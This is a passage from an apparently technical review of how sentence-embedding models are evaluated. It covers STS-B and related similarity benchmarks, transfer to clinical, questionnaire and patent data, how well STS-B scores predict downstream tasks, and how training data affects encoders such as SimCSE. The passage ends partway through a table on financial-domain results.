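Choi and colleagues tuned a BERT bi-encoder on NLI data and STS-B and then scored it on all five sets. It reached 89.57 on STS14 and 89.76 on STS15, compared with 85.32 on the STS-B test. Scoring higher on supposedly new data than on the model's own benchmark is suspicious. The sets evidently differ in difficulty as well as in overlap, since the same model scored 87.49 on STS13, where only a third of the pairs are shared, and 72.37 on STS12, where more than half are.

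These contests could still provide a proper transfer test. About 7,000 of their pairs were left out of STS-B, including dictionary glosses, machine translations, student answers and tweets matched with news stories. Scoring a model fine-tuned on STS-B on those pairs alone would test it on text from new sources, scored on the same 0–5 scale.

When nobody has tuned the model on STS-B, the only problem with the overlap is that the tests partly repeat each other. This is the case in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), which uses plain cosine scores in its similarity tests, with no training on rated pairs. The repetition also affects averages over many tests. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compares 26 embedding models and ten large language models on ten similarity tasks. Six of the ten are STS-B and STS12 to STS16, so an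 average over all ten mostly measures performance on one family of data.

STS-B's test split differs slightly from its training split. Rep and Čeperić found that their models did worse on the test pairs than on the development pairs, and that the ratings are distributed differently in the two. Some files also appear in only one split. When they divided the data again so that each part had a similar range of ratings, BERT-large's test score rose from 86.5 to 89.0, and the gap between its development and test scores shrank from 4.1 points to 0.8. The new division also mixed the sources, so either change could be responsible.

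### Clinical notes and biomedical articles

Hospital records differ more from captions and headlines. The best-known rated collection of clinical sentence pairs came out in two versions, in 2018 and 2019. According to *Evaluating Embedding Frameworks for Scientific Domain* (2025), the 2019 version has 2,054 pairs, with sentences averaging about 19 words, compared with 10 in STS-B. Two experienced clinical annotators rated the pairs, and their agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Their disagreement limits how closely any model can match the ratings.

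Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Configurations and Data Augmentation*, trained BERT-base on 1,233 of the clinical pairs and tested it on 412 others. They did the same separately for STS-B and SICK, each time training and testing on the same collection, and also tried training only the output layer while the encoder stayed frozen:

| BERT-base, classification token | STS-B | SICK | Clinical pairs |
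|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 67.9 | 52.1 | 28.4 |
| Tuned encoder | 89.6 | 82.9 | 81.9 |

The bottom row gives a rough idea of the score to expect on each collection. Even after training on clinical pairs, BERT scores about 8 points lower on them than on STS-B. A model tuned on STS-B that scored 75 on clinical text would be 15 points below its benchmark score, but only 7 points below a model trained on clinical pairs. The smaller clinical training set accounts for some of the 8 points, because Wang and colleagues also found that the STS-B score falls when they train on fewer of its pairs.

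They did not report how a model tuned only on STS-B scores on the clinical pairs, which would have been the cleanest measure of transfer. They did try tuning on STS-B before the clinical pairs. This raised the score of a BERT model with an extra convolutional layer from 80.7 to 82.5, but the gain on Pearson was only 0.2. Tuning on general pairs first did no harm here, but it added little to clinical training.

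Scores dropped less between the two medical sources. BIOSSES contains 100 sentence pairs from biomedical research articles, rated from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues tested two of their clinically tuned models on it without further training. The plain one scored about 79, down from 81.9 on the clinical pairs. The other had the convolutional layer, the STS-B stage and extra training pairs made by translating the originals into Chinese and back. It scored 82.83, almost the same as its 83.0 on clinical text. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval around 82.83 is about 76 to 88, so the two models are not clearly different. Hospital notes and research articles differ in style but share a lot of vocabulary, which may be why the drop is small.

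### Pairs that punish word overlap

In all these tests, the topic, sentence style and raters change together. They change much less in STS3k, a set of 2,800 pairs of single-clause sentences on everyday subjects built by Fodor and colleagues. Each pair received about 20 ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average ratings from two halves of the raters correlated at 0.95. Shared words are a good guide to similarity in meaning for 1,065 ordinary pairs, as they are in STS-B, but a poor guide for the other 1,735, which Fodor and colleagues call adversarial.

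The adversarial pairs are mainly of two types. In swaps, the two sentences contain the same words in different roles. For example, the professor asks the student for help in one sentence, and the student asks the professor in the other. In added-modifier pairs, one sentence adds detail to the other, as when "The plane crashed in the desert" is paired with "The cargo plane crashed in the rocky desert near the oasis at night." The raters found the added-modifier pairs more similar than the swaps, which is the opposite of the order given by counting shared words.

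| Model | STS-B test | STS3k, ordinary pairs | STS3k, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 68.9 | 80.0 | −29.1 |
| MPNet encoder | 83.6 | 86.6 | 14.5 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 83.5 | 89.0 | 18.4 |
| DefSent (RoBERTa-large) | 81.2 | 86.8 | 49.4 |
| VerbNet-CN | – | 65.2 | 64.7 |

Averaged word vectors ignore word order, so they rank the pairs in the wrong order and get a negative score. Fodor and colleagues built VerbNet-CN to show what the encoders lack. It labels who did what to whom in each sentence, compares agent with agent, verb with verb and so on, and takes a weighted average. It represents word meaning much more crudely than a transformer does, so it does worse on ordinary pairs, but it scores the same on both halves.

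None of the encoders drops on the ordinary pairs, although these come from a new source with new raters and a different scale. All of them drop by at least 37 points on the adversarial pairs, which have the same raters and scale as the ordinary pairs and much the same sentence structure. That is stronger evidence for a shortcut than anything in the 50 definitions. But these encoders' scores did not come from training on STS-B. The MPNet model (which the paper calls SentBERT) learned from a large collection of paired sentences, and DefSent learned to match words with their dictionary definitions. Since encoders trained in several different ways fail on the adversarial pairs, tuning on STS-B is at most one cause.

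Fodor and colleagues also tuned the MPNet encoder on STS3k. Before tuning, its correlation on the adversarial pairs was about 0.17. Training on only the ordinary pairs raised this to 0.4, while training on a random sample of both kinds gave a correlation of 0.8 or more on the held-out pairs. The architecture can represent the difference between asking and being asked, and it learns to use that difference when the training pairs require it.

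Part of the gap may also come from how STS3k's raters judged similarity. They were told to consider the individual words as well as the overall meaning. Turning a sentence into the passive lowered its average rating by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the passive describes the same event. On STS-B's scale such a pair should get a 5, so a model that followed the STS-B standard perfectly would still lose some points on STS3k.

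Rewording an existing test is a cheaper way to find out whether a score depends on particular words. *PTEB* (2025) describes a benchmark in which large language models paraphrase the test sentences each time someone runs the evaluation. Average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets. According to *PTEB*, this suggests that high original scores may rest partly on shortcuts in the wording. Some of the fall must come from bad paraphrases, though, because human raters judged only 70% of the paraphrases in Hausa, and 84% in both French and Swahili, close enough in meaning to the original.

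### Questionnaires and expert judgement

Two studies from 2026 compare models with human judgements that have nothing to do with the 0–5 scale.

*Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires* (Kainz, Labek and Viviani, 2026) used answers from 502 German speakers to two personality questionnaires. People tend to answer similarly worded questions in similar ways, so a good similarity model should partly predict how strongly the answers to different questions correlate. The paper tested seven existing cross-encoders tuned to score similarity. On English versions of the questions, their scores explained between 17% and 34% of the variation in the strength of the correlations. Two cross-encoders trained only to rank English web pages explained 1% and 3%.

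Similarity tuning thus seems to teach something that carries over to questions about a person's moods and habits, which are quite unlike news and captions. Such tuning is not essential, since a commercial multilingual reranker did best of all the cross-encoders, with 37%. The percentages can't be compared with STS-B scores, because answers correlate for reasons other than wording, and even a perfect similarity model would leave much of the variation unexplained.

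The German versions of the questions differed from the benchmark in language as well as in the kind of text. All seven models were trained mainly on English. One of them, a compressed RoBERTa, fell from 30% on the English questions to 6% on the German ones, while RoBERTa-base scored 23% on English and 25% on German. Kainz and colleagues conclude that how well a model predicts the answers depends more on how it was trained than on whether it is a bi-encoder or a cross-encoder.

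*Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) measures how well people agree with each other on the same material, which most of these tests do not. Experts judged which Danish policy issues belong close together. Where the differences between issues were large enough, the experts agreed well, with a reliability of at least 0.8. The best embedding models fell 18 to 27 percentage points short of the experts' reliability, and vague labels cannot explain that shortfall. Because these are general-purpose embedding models, the result shows that current models miss distinctions that specialists make, but it doesn't show that tuning removed them.

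### A case where tuning did harm

The clearest recent example of harm comes from patent search rather than similarity scoring. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) tests four embedding models on an outside collection of patents, both as released and after further tuning on a smaller collection about assistive technology. It measures nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant patents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

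Tuning improved search on the assistive-technology patents but generally lowered scores on the outside collection. The two models with the highest initial scores there, 0.541 and 0.536, scored lower after tuning with either method tested. Results for the two weaker models were mixed. The paper attributes the drop to the tuned models having fitted citation patterns peculiar to the small patent collection used for tuning.

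Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion predicts this pattern and may also explain why harm from fine-tuning is hard to find in the studies of BERT on similarity. A modern embedding model that already transfers well can lose more from training on a few thousand pairs of one kind than untuned BERT, which scores similarity poorly to begin with.

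## Whether a high STS-B score predicts other tasks

People who download an encoder usually want it for a job such as finding duplicate questions on a forum, and they often choose one by its STS-B score. Wang, Reimers and Gurevych (2021), in *TSDAE*, tested this way of choosing by comparing STS-B scores with results on four practical tasks:

| Task | What the encoder has to do |
|---|---|
| AskUbuntu | Rank 20 questions from a technical forum by similarity to a given question |
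| CQADupStack | Find duplicates of a question among about 39,000 posts, on each of 12 forums |
| Twitter paraphrases | Rank pairs of tweets so that paraphrases come first |
| SciDocs | Given a paper's title, find 5 related papers among 30 |

They scored every task by average precision. For each question, they calculated the share of relevant results from the top of the ranked list down to each relevant result, then averaged those shares. If the relevant results are in positions 1 and 4, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75, or 75 on the scale used below.

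### What the STS-B stage adds

The cleanest comparison is between two BERT-base bi-encoders, one trained on NLI pairs with the contrastive loss and the other trained the same way and then on STS-B with squared error. The table also includes scores for untuned BERT and, as an upper bound, for encoders tuned on labelled data from each task.

| Model | STS-B | AskUbuntu | CQADupStack | Twitter | SciDocs | Task average |
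|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned BERT | about 47 | 48.5 | 6.5 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| NLI | 83.9 | 53.4 | 11.8 | 72.7 | 70.1 | 52.0 |
| NLI, then STS-B | 87.3 | 54.5 | 12.9 | 72.2 | 69.4 | 52.3 |
| Tuned on the task | – | 63.8 | 16.3 | 78.7 | 87.9 | 61.6 |

The model tuned with both stages beats untuned BERT on every task, and its average is 6 points higher, about two fifths of the way to the upper bound. Almost all of that gain comes from the NLI stage. The STS-B stage added 3.4 points on STS-B but only 0.3 to the practical average, with small gains on the two forum tasks and small losses on the other two. Most of the STS-B improvement therefore did not carry over to the practical tasks, though the shortfall is modest because there was not much left to gain on STS-B either.

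The result looks different from the one on computing definitions, where adding STS-B raised the scores of all six of Chandrasekaran and Mago's encoders, by 14 points on average. Their test used human ratings from 0 to 5, the kind of judgement that encoders learn from STS-B. None of the four practical tasks requires a graded rating.

### A correlation of about zero, and its flaw

Wang, Reimers and Gurevych also compare eight methods and conclude that a strong STS-B score is not a good indicator of performance on specific tasks. Five of the methods use no labels, including their own, TSDAE, which trains an encoder to rebuild sentences from damaged copies. Contrastive Tension resembles SimCSE, and BERT-flow reshapes BERT's output vectors without changing its weights. USE-large is a Google encoder trained on several labelled datasets.

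| Method | STS-B (rank) | Task average (rank) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, then STS-B | 87.3 (1) | 52.3 (5) | 16 |
| NLI | 83.9 (2) | 52.0 (6) | 16 |
| USE-large | 80.9 (3) | 54.7 (2) | 1 |
| Contrastive Tension | 73.9 (4) | 52.4 (4) | 0 |
| SimCSE | 73.8 (5) | 50.6 (7) | 4 |
| TSDAE | 66.0 (6) | 55.2 (1) | 25 |
| BERT-flow | 48.9 (7) | 49.2 (8) | 1 |
| Masked-word training | 47.3 (8) | 52.9 (3) | 25 |

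The squared differences add up to 88, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 88)/(8 × 63), or −0.05.

However, for the five methods that train without labels, the STS-B scores come from encoders trained on Wikipedia sentences, and the task averages from encoders trained on unlabelled text from each task. Masked-word training on Wikipedia left BERT at 47.3 on STS-B, about where it started, because its pre-training had already included Wikipedia. The same training on forum posts, tweets and paper titles raised its task average from 46.3 to 52.9. The table therefore partly compares encoders trained on text from the target tasks with encoders that were not. USE-large also had an advantage, since its training data included text from the same domains as AskUbuntu and CQADupStack.

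If we keep only the models with the same weights in both columns and add untuned BERT, the correlation becomes 0.4. Neither these four models nor the original eight are enough to establish a relationship. Fisher's transformation gives a 95% interval of about −0.7 to 0.7 for the original correlation across eight models.

### Three reasons the scores might diverge

Wang, Reimers and Gurevych give three explanations, one of which is vocabulary. STS-B's sentences require no specialist knowledge, so the benchmark can't show how an encoder handles posts about a Linux driver. Vocabulary can't be the full explanation, because the STS-B stage helped slightly on the technical forums and hurt slightly on tweets.

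The datasets also differ in balance. Similar and dissimilar pairs are about equally common in STS-B, whereas a CQADupStack question has on average 1.1 duplicates among 39,000 candidates. If an encoder wrongly gave a high score to 1% of unrelated pairs, that would lower its STS-B score only slightly, but on CQADupStack it could rank 390 wrong posts above the right one.

A high STS-B score may also fail to predict results on other tasks because it gives equal weight to ranking similar and dissimilar pairs. Suppose two encoders each rank ten pairs from most to least similar and make one mistake. The first swaps the pairs that belong in places 1 and 4, and the second swaps those in places 7 and 10. Both get a Spearman correlation of 0.89, but only the first would give a user the wrong top result.

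### Testing the measure on older systems

Reimers and Gurevych had already taken this view in 2016, in their paper with Beyer on choosing systems by Pearson score. They scored 14 pre-BERT systems on rated pairs from the 2012 SemEval contest, then used each system for three tasks: classifying how heavily 95 short answers about computer science copied from Wikipedia, deciding whether two German newspaper articles were related, and picking a related article out of a set.

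They computed 16 different measures on the rated pairs and checked how well each one's ranking of the systems matched the ranking on each job. The table gives five of them as rank correlations:

| Measure on the rated pairs | Copying | Related or not | Finding the related article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Spearman | −0.34 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| nDCG on the top 3, 5 and 10 pairs | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
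| F1 for pairs below 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| F1 for pairs above 3.5 | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.28 |

F1 combines precision, the share of pairs a system puts in a group that belong there, with recall, the share of pairs belonging there that it finds. Neither Pearson nor Spearman correlation was much use for choosing a system. A system's results on one task predicted its results on another far better, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.91, even though one task was in English and the other two were in German.

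The table only partly supports the idea that similar pairs matter most. The measure based only on the top few pairs did better than the two correlations, but F1 for highly similar pairs did worst of all 16 measures, and F1 for dissimilar pairs was among the best. The F1 measures use fixed cut-offs, so they also depend on whether a system's scores fit the 0–5 scale. With only 14 systems, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 to be clearly different from zero, so most of these figures are weak evidence. Reimers and colleagues recommend choosing the measure to suit the job, such as Pearson if the job uses the score itself or nDCG if only the top results matter.

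### The same sentences with a different measure

*Just Rank* (Wang, Kuo and Li, 2022), a larger study, compares the STS-B scores of 67 embedding models with their accuracy on eight text classification tasks, many of them about sentiment. Of the models, 38 were built from word vectors and 29 from neural networks. The rank correlations were all positive but mostly weak, from 0.21 to 0.53.

They then took the quarter of pairs with the highest ratings in STS-B and in STR, a newer set of rated pairs, and mixed their sentences into a pool of about 25,000. An encoder's score was the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour in the pool was their partner. This score correlated with the classification results at 0.46 to 0.89. When they used only the STS-B pairs, the correlations on three of the tasks were 0.66, 0.78 and 0.75, compared with 0.33, 0.46 and 0.40 for the usual STS-B score. Since both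 scores use STS-B sentences and ratings, much of the usual score's weakness as a predictor seems to come from how the benchmark is scored.

They also found that whitening can raise the STS-B score without improving the encoder for other tasks. Whitening makes a set of vectors more isotropic, much like the direction removal that Rajaee and Pilehvar tried. It raised untuned BERT's STS-B score from 47.3 to 71.8, mainly by ordering the less similar pairs better, but lowered its accuracy on a set of film reviews from 85.2% to 80.2%. In the same comparison of six embeddings, BERT's classification token had the lowest STS-B score (20.3) and the highest accuracy on both sentiment tasks.

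Sentiment classification is an odd test for a similarity score, though, because the classifier has to separate sentences that are otherwise similar, such as "I loved the film" and "I hated the film." A low correlation with tasks like this is weak evidence about whether STS-B scores predict search performance.

Wang, Kuo and Li also criticise the ratings. They argue that the line between a 1 and a 2 is vague and that raters judge each pair on its own. People find it easier to say which of two sentences is closer to a third. STR's raters made comparisons, but the models' scores on STR still correlated negatively with their scores on all eight classification tasks, so better ratings alone evidently didn't fix the problem.

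### The case for a model tuned on STS-B

Herbold (2023) takes the opposite view in *Semantic similarity prediction is better than other semantic similarity measures*. To check whether a generated text means the same as a reference text, Herbold proposes STSScore, which is the output of a RoBERTa-base cross-encoder tuned on STS-B, divided by 5. Herbold compares it with three common alternatives. BLEU counts shared word sequences, BERTScore matches the words of the two texts by their RoBERTa vectors, and the third, labelled S-BERT, is the cosine from a small bi-encoder trained with the contrastive loss on a billion sentences.

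The four test sets were the STS-B test pairs, a Microsoft corpus of news sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not, Quora question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, and English translations of Chinese text, with each translation graded for quality by people. For the paraphrase and duplicate sets, the table gives the average score of the non-matching pairs, then of the matching pairs.

| Measure | STS-B (Spearman) | News paraphrases | Quora questions | Translations (Spearman) |
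|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0.11 / 0.18 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.37 |
| S-BERT | 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.86 | 0.24 |
| STSScore | 0.89 | 0.61 / 0.84 | 0.44 / 0.76 | 0.34 |

STSScore was the best at separating paraphrases from other news pairs. It was about level with S-BERT on the Quora questions, although S-BERT had been trained on about a quarter of them. BERTScore did slightly better than STSScore on translations, where the grades also reflect fluency and style.

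Herbold also repeated the tests with a BERT-base cross-encoder tuned on STS-B. It scored lower than the first model on both STS-B (0.82) and translations (0.18), and it separated matching from non-matching pairs less well on the other two sets. Of these two models, the one with the higher STS-B score also did better on the other tasks.

The Quora result is the most convincing of the four, because STS-B contains no Quora data. The news result is weaker evidence of transfer, because STS-B's newswire paraphrases came from the same Microsoft corpus. The comparison between STSScore and S-BERT also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on STS-B, because STSScore is a cross-encoder and S-BERT is a bi-encoder. A fairer test would compare STSScore with a cross-encoder tuned on other data, or with a bi-encoder tuned on STS-B.

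Herbold's results are compatible with those of Wang, Reimers and Gurevych because the tasks differ. In Herbold's tests, as in STS-B, the model scores a pair of texts. In forum search, it has to pick one post out of thousands, and a cross-encoder alone is too slow for that.

### How embedding models are judged in 2026

Among current embedding models, similarity scores correlate much more closely with retrieval scores. El Assadi and colleagues give average scores for 26 models on ten similarity tasks and six retrieval tasks. The rank correlation between the two averages is 0.74, and between similarity and classification it is 0.66. Part of this must come from general quality, since the models range from weak to strong and strong models tend to do well at everything. There are still large exceptions, such as Salesforce's SFR-2, which ranks 23rd of the 26 on similarity but first on both classification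 and clustering.

STS-B scores also do little to distinguish the best models. In El Assadi and colleagues' sample of STS-B pairs, the top embedding model scored 94.9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model not trained to produce embeddings, scored 92.6. Kumar, Upadhye and Piedy (2026), in *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity*, write that STS-B has little dialect or mixed-language text, so a high score may hide poor performance for some groups of speakers.

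Researchers now mostly use STS-B as one test among many. The standard collection is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which also covers search, classification and clustering. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists ten similarity datasets from MTEB, including STS-B, SICK, BIOSSES and STS12 to STS16. *MMTEB* describes its multilingual successor, which has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. The usual search benchmarks are BEIR and the harder BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning. El Assadi and colleagues report that a strong embedding model scored 63.1 on BEIR and 22.3 on BRIGHT.

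A larger benchmark can still mislead if models train on it. According to *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), developers now routinely train models on BEIR datasets, and the more than 400 models on MTEB's leaderboard differ only marginally, which suggests that the benchmark is saturated or that models have overfitted to it.

In October 2025, InfoQ (2025) reported that Hugging Face had introduced RTEB, a search benchmark that combines public datasets with private ones that developers cannot train on. According to *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a model that scores much higher on the public sets than on the private ones was probably trained on the public data or tuned to it. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard covers 30 tasks in 22 languages, but the maintainers have temporarily removed its column of private scores.

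## Same model, different training data

BERT-base trained with the same program can score from 78 to 86 on STS-B, depending on which sentence pairs it is trained on. Most experiments that fix the architecture and vary the training data measure the result on STS-B or similar benchmarks, and only a few cover other fields.

### One recipe, several sources of pairs

While developing SimCSE, Gao and colleagues trained BERT-base with the contrastive loss and changed only the source of the matching pairs. They used pairs of Quora questions with the same meaning, pairs of Flickr30k captions drawn from the five written for each photo, and five million ParaNMT paraphrases produced by machine translation. From SNLI and MultiNLI, they tried the pairs under each label separately, treating even contradictions as matches. They also repeated most runs with 134,000 pairs from each source, the number available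 from Quora, to control for dataset size.

| Matching pairs | Pairs available | Score with 134,000 | Score with all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence with itself (no labels) | 1 million | – | 82.5 |
| Quora questions | 134,000 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Captions of the same photo | 318,000 | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| Machine-made paraphrases | 5 million | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| NLI, entailment | 314,000 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| NLI, neutral | 314,000 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
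| NLI, contradiction | 314,000 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| NLI, entailment, with contradictions as hard negatives | 314,000 | – | 86.2 |

All scores are on the STS-B development pairs. Training on five million paraphrases gives a score 6.2 points lower than training on 314,000 entailment pairs, and slightly lower than training on a small sample of the same paraphrases. Models trained on Quora questions, captions or paraphrases all score below the version trained without labels.

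Contradictory pairs are the worst choice of match, but training on them still raises the score. According to Rajaee and Pilehvar, untuned BERT with mean pooling scores about 54 on the same development pairs, so training it to bring contradictory sentences together adds more than 20 points. The two sentences in a contradictory pair usually describe related scenes, such as a football game and a baseball game, while the other sentences in the batch are about something else. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning to put sentences on the same subject together, and the choice of pairs accounts for the last eight or nine points.

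Neutral pairs, in which the second sentence may or may not be true given the first, work better as positives than Quora's duplicate questions. But when Gao and colleagues used them as hard negatives alongside contradictions, the score fell from 86.2 to 85.3. Neutral sentences are partly similar in meaning, so pushing them away from the anchor wrongly trains the encoder to treat them as dissimilar.

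Small gaps in the table mean little, because scores vary with the random seed. Jian, Gao and Vosoughi (2022), in *Non-Linguistic Supervision for Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings*, trained the label-free version five times with different seeds, and its average over seven similarity tests had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The gap between Quora questions and captions is therefore too small to rank them, but entailment pairs probably do beat both. Gao and colleagues also used the settings of their final NLI model for every source, and other settings might have suited the paraphrases better.

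### Word overlap as the proposed cause

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why NLI data works well. Crowd workers wrote the pairs, so the quality is high, and the two sentences of an entailment pair share fewer words than those of a typical paraphrase. Gao and colleagues measured overlap as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both sentences. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and "Some men are playing a ..." share two words and have 13 in total, so their overlap is 4/13, or 31%. "How can I learn French fast?" and "How do I learn French quickly?" share four words and have 12 in total, so their overlap is 8/12, or 67%. The average overlap is 39% for entailment pairs, 55% for ParaNMT and 60% for Quora.

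Word overlap between paired sentences matters because the negatives, which are random sentences from the batch, rarely share more than a few common words with the anchor. If the true partner shares most of the anchor's words, the encoder can find it by matching words, and the loss becomes small before the encoder has learned anything about synonyms. When the partner shares only "a" and "playing", the encoder has to relate "males" to "men" and "soccer" to "sport".

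This explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it. The model scores 3.1 points higher when trained on Quora pairs than on ParaNMT pairs, even though the Quora pairs have more overlap. The sources also differ in sentence length, subject, and who or what wrote the sentences. A stronger test would split one dataset into high-overlap and low-overlap halves and train the model on each separately.

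There is better evidence that Quora data teach a model to rely on shared words. The Quora collection has about 400,000 pairs of questions, but only about 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases. That leaves about 200 examples from which a model could learn that word order changes the meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) created more such examples for *PAWS*. Their program replaced words in a question with other words of the same type from that question, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?", and a language model filtered out unnatural results. Five people then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

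BERT tuned on Quora pairs was right on more than 90% of new Quora pairs but only 33% of the word-swapped ones. Since 31% of the word-swapped pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answered "paraphrase" would do about as well. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports nearly the same figures, 91.3% and 32.2%. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 word-swapped pairs, which made up about 3% of the new training data, accuracy on such pairs rose to 85% and accuracy on Quora did not fall. The model was the same each time, so the failure came from gaps in the Quora data. Fodor and colleagues found much the same with MPNet, which learned to tell who did what to whom once the training pairs required it.

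### How far the ranking depends on the test

More than a third of STS-B's pairs come from image and video captions, and SNLI was also built from photo captions. Some of the advantage of NLI data could come from training on text similar to the test set. Caption data alone is not enough, since the model trained on Flickr30k pairs scored only 81.4.

*On the Language Encoder of Contrastive Cross-modal Models* (2023) compares two ways of adding sentence training to the text encoder of a model that learns to match images with text. One version was trained on NLI pairs with their labels, and the other on the same sentences without labels, each matched with itself. The unlabelled version did worse on a standard collection of sentence tests, so the sentences themselves do not account for the gain.

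Familiar text may still affect how much a model gains from NLI training. The final SimCSE model trained on NLI pairs beats the one trained without labels by 8.2 points on SICK and 7.4 on the STS-B test set, but by only 2.3 on each of STS13 and STS16. SICK was written from image descriptions, like much of the NLI data. *ParaNMT-50M* (2017) had pointed out this similarity for InferSent, a pre-BERT encoder trained on SNLI and MultiNLI.

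That paper also reports the opposite ranking to SimCSE's. Its embeddings, trained on machine-made paraphrases, scored about 10 points higher than InferSent on similarity tests. The two encoders had different architectures and training objectives, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A BERT-base bi-encoder trained on NLI pairs scores 77.0 on the STS-B test set with Sentence-BERT's three-way classification objective and 84.3 with the contrastive loss, a gap about as large as the one between the best and worst data sources in SimCSE's table. SimCSE's finding that NLI pairs are better than paraphrases therefore comes from one training method and may not hold for others.

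*Japanese SimCSE Technical Report* (Tsukagoshi, Sasano and Takeda, 2023) varied the data more systematically. It compared five NLI training sets and four collections of unlabelled text, fixed the number of training examples at about one million, and averaged every score over five runs. With one Japanese BERT-large, the best NLI set was a filtered machine translation of SNLI, and a ChatGPT translation of MultiNLI did relatively poorly. For training on unlabelled text, Wikipedia seemed a better source than general web pages.

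MultiNLI covers ten genres, so one might expect it to transfer better than SNLI, but the two Japanese tests were unlikely to show this. One is a translation of SICK and the other consists of Japanese photo captions, so both favour an encoder trained on captions, like those in SNLI. Tsukagoshi and colleagues don't test any other kind of text.

The amount and quality of the NLI data also matter. Jian and colleagues trained supervised SimCSE on smaller and smaller subsets of the 314,000 examples. With 30,000 examples, it was about as good as their label-free model, which was the same encoder trained on Wikipedia sentences alongside unrelated images. When they randomly deleted about 40% of the words in the NLI data, supervised SimCSE did worse than that model. Labelled pairs therefore offer little advantage over label-free training when there are few of them or many are faulty, which is often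 the case for languages other than English.

### Abstracts, Reddit posts and a billion pairs

The Reddit experiment by González-Márquez and colleagues, described earlier, separated learning to represent whole sentences from learning about one field. It was one of four runs with MPNet, all tested on predicting the topics of abstracts submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The other three runs trained one each on arXiv abstracts, abstracts from the biology archive bioRxiv, and the ICLR abstracts themselves. Each run used about 24,000 texts.

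The Reddit copy gained 14.7 points but scored 5.3 points lower than the copy trained on ICLR abstracts. The arXiv and bioRxiv copies did better than the Reddit copy, presumably because scientific abstracts resemble one another. The field of the training text therefore mattered, but less than training on whole texts at all. The test measures grouping by topic, and a test of graded similarity could divide the gain differently between the two.

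González-Márquez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training MPNet on ICLR abstracts and testing it on 19 tasks from MTEB. They made training pairs from the abstracts in two ways, by pairing excerpts and by using SimCSE's dropout method. The last column of the table shows results for a Sentence Transformers model that also started from MPNet but was trained on more than a billion pairs of many kinds.

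| Test | Untuned MPNet | Abstracts, dropout pairs | Abstracts, excerpt pairs | Over a billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 52.0 | 67.9 | 71.7 | 83.4 |
| Related scientific papers | 56.1 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 88.7 |
| Grouping Reddit posts | 37.4 | 49.5 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 66.5 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 61.8 | 66.2 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 52.8 | 51.6 | 49.7 | 55.0 |
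| Average by type of task | 38.9 | 46.9 | 51.8 | 58.8 |

Training on machine learning abstracts, without similarity ratings, raised the STS-B score by almost 20 points, nearly two thirds of the gain from training on a billion pairs. STS-B's sentences about guitars and football have nothing to do with machine learning, so almost all of this gain must come from a general improvement in judging similarity.

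The same training lowered sentiment accuracy by 4 points on Amazon reviews and 3 points on tweets, although it raised accuracy on film reviews. Excerpts from one abstract share a subject, and scientific abstracts rarely express strong feelings, so nothing in this process trains the encoder to represent tone. Other starting models did not consistently show these losses, and with BERT and RoBERTa the average classification score hardly changed.

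Some scores in the last column are probably too high. On the related-papers test, the correct answers are papers linked by citation, and the billion training pairs included citation pairs from the same dataset.

Pre-training text matters most when the new text is unlike the tuning data. González-Márquez and colleagues trained a network the same size as MPNet from random starting weights, using only excerpt pairs. When they tested it on the collection it had trained on, it scored an average of 2.6 points below the pre-trained MPNet. When they trained it on ICLR abstracts and tested it on the MTEB tasks other than classification, it scored 18.9 points below. A network can learn to organise a small collection of texts by training on that collection alone, but it cannot gain the general knowledge of language that other texts require.

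### Pre-training on financial text

If the pre-training text matters this much, an encoder pre-trained on documents from one field should do better in that field. In *FinMTEB*, Tang and Yang (2025) tested this for finance on 64 datasets in English and Chinese, drawn from news, annual reports, regulatory filings and earnings calls. They included BERT and FinBERT, which share a design with 110 million weights but were pre-trained on different text. Neither had been tuned for similarity.

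The paper's text gives an average of 0.5812 for BERT and 0.6721 for FinBERT, a gain of 15.6%. But its results table gives 0.3247 and 0.3978, which are the averages of the seven task scores listed beside them. FinBERT scores higher in both. The figures below come from the table, which covers the English datasets. A similarity score of 0.42 in the table means a Spearman correlation of 42.

| Model | Financial similarity | Search | Average of seven tasks |
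|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.4845 | 0.2084 | 0.4212 |
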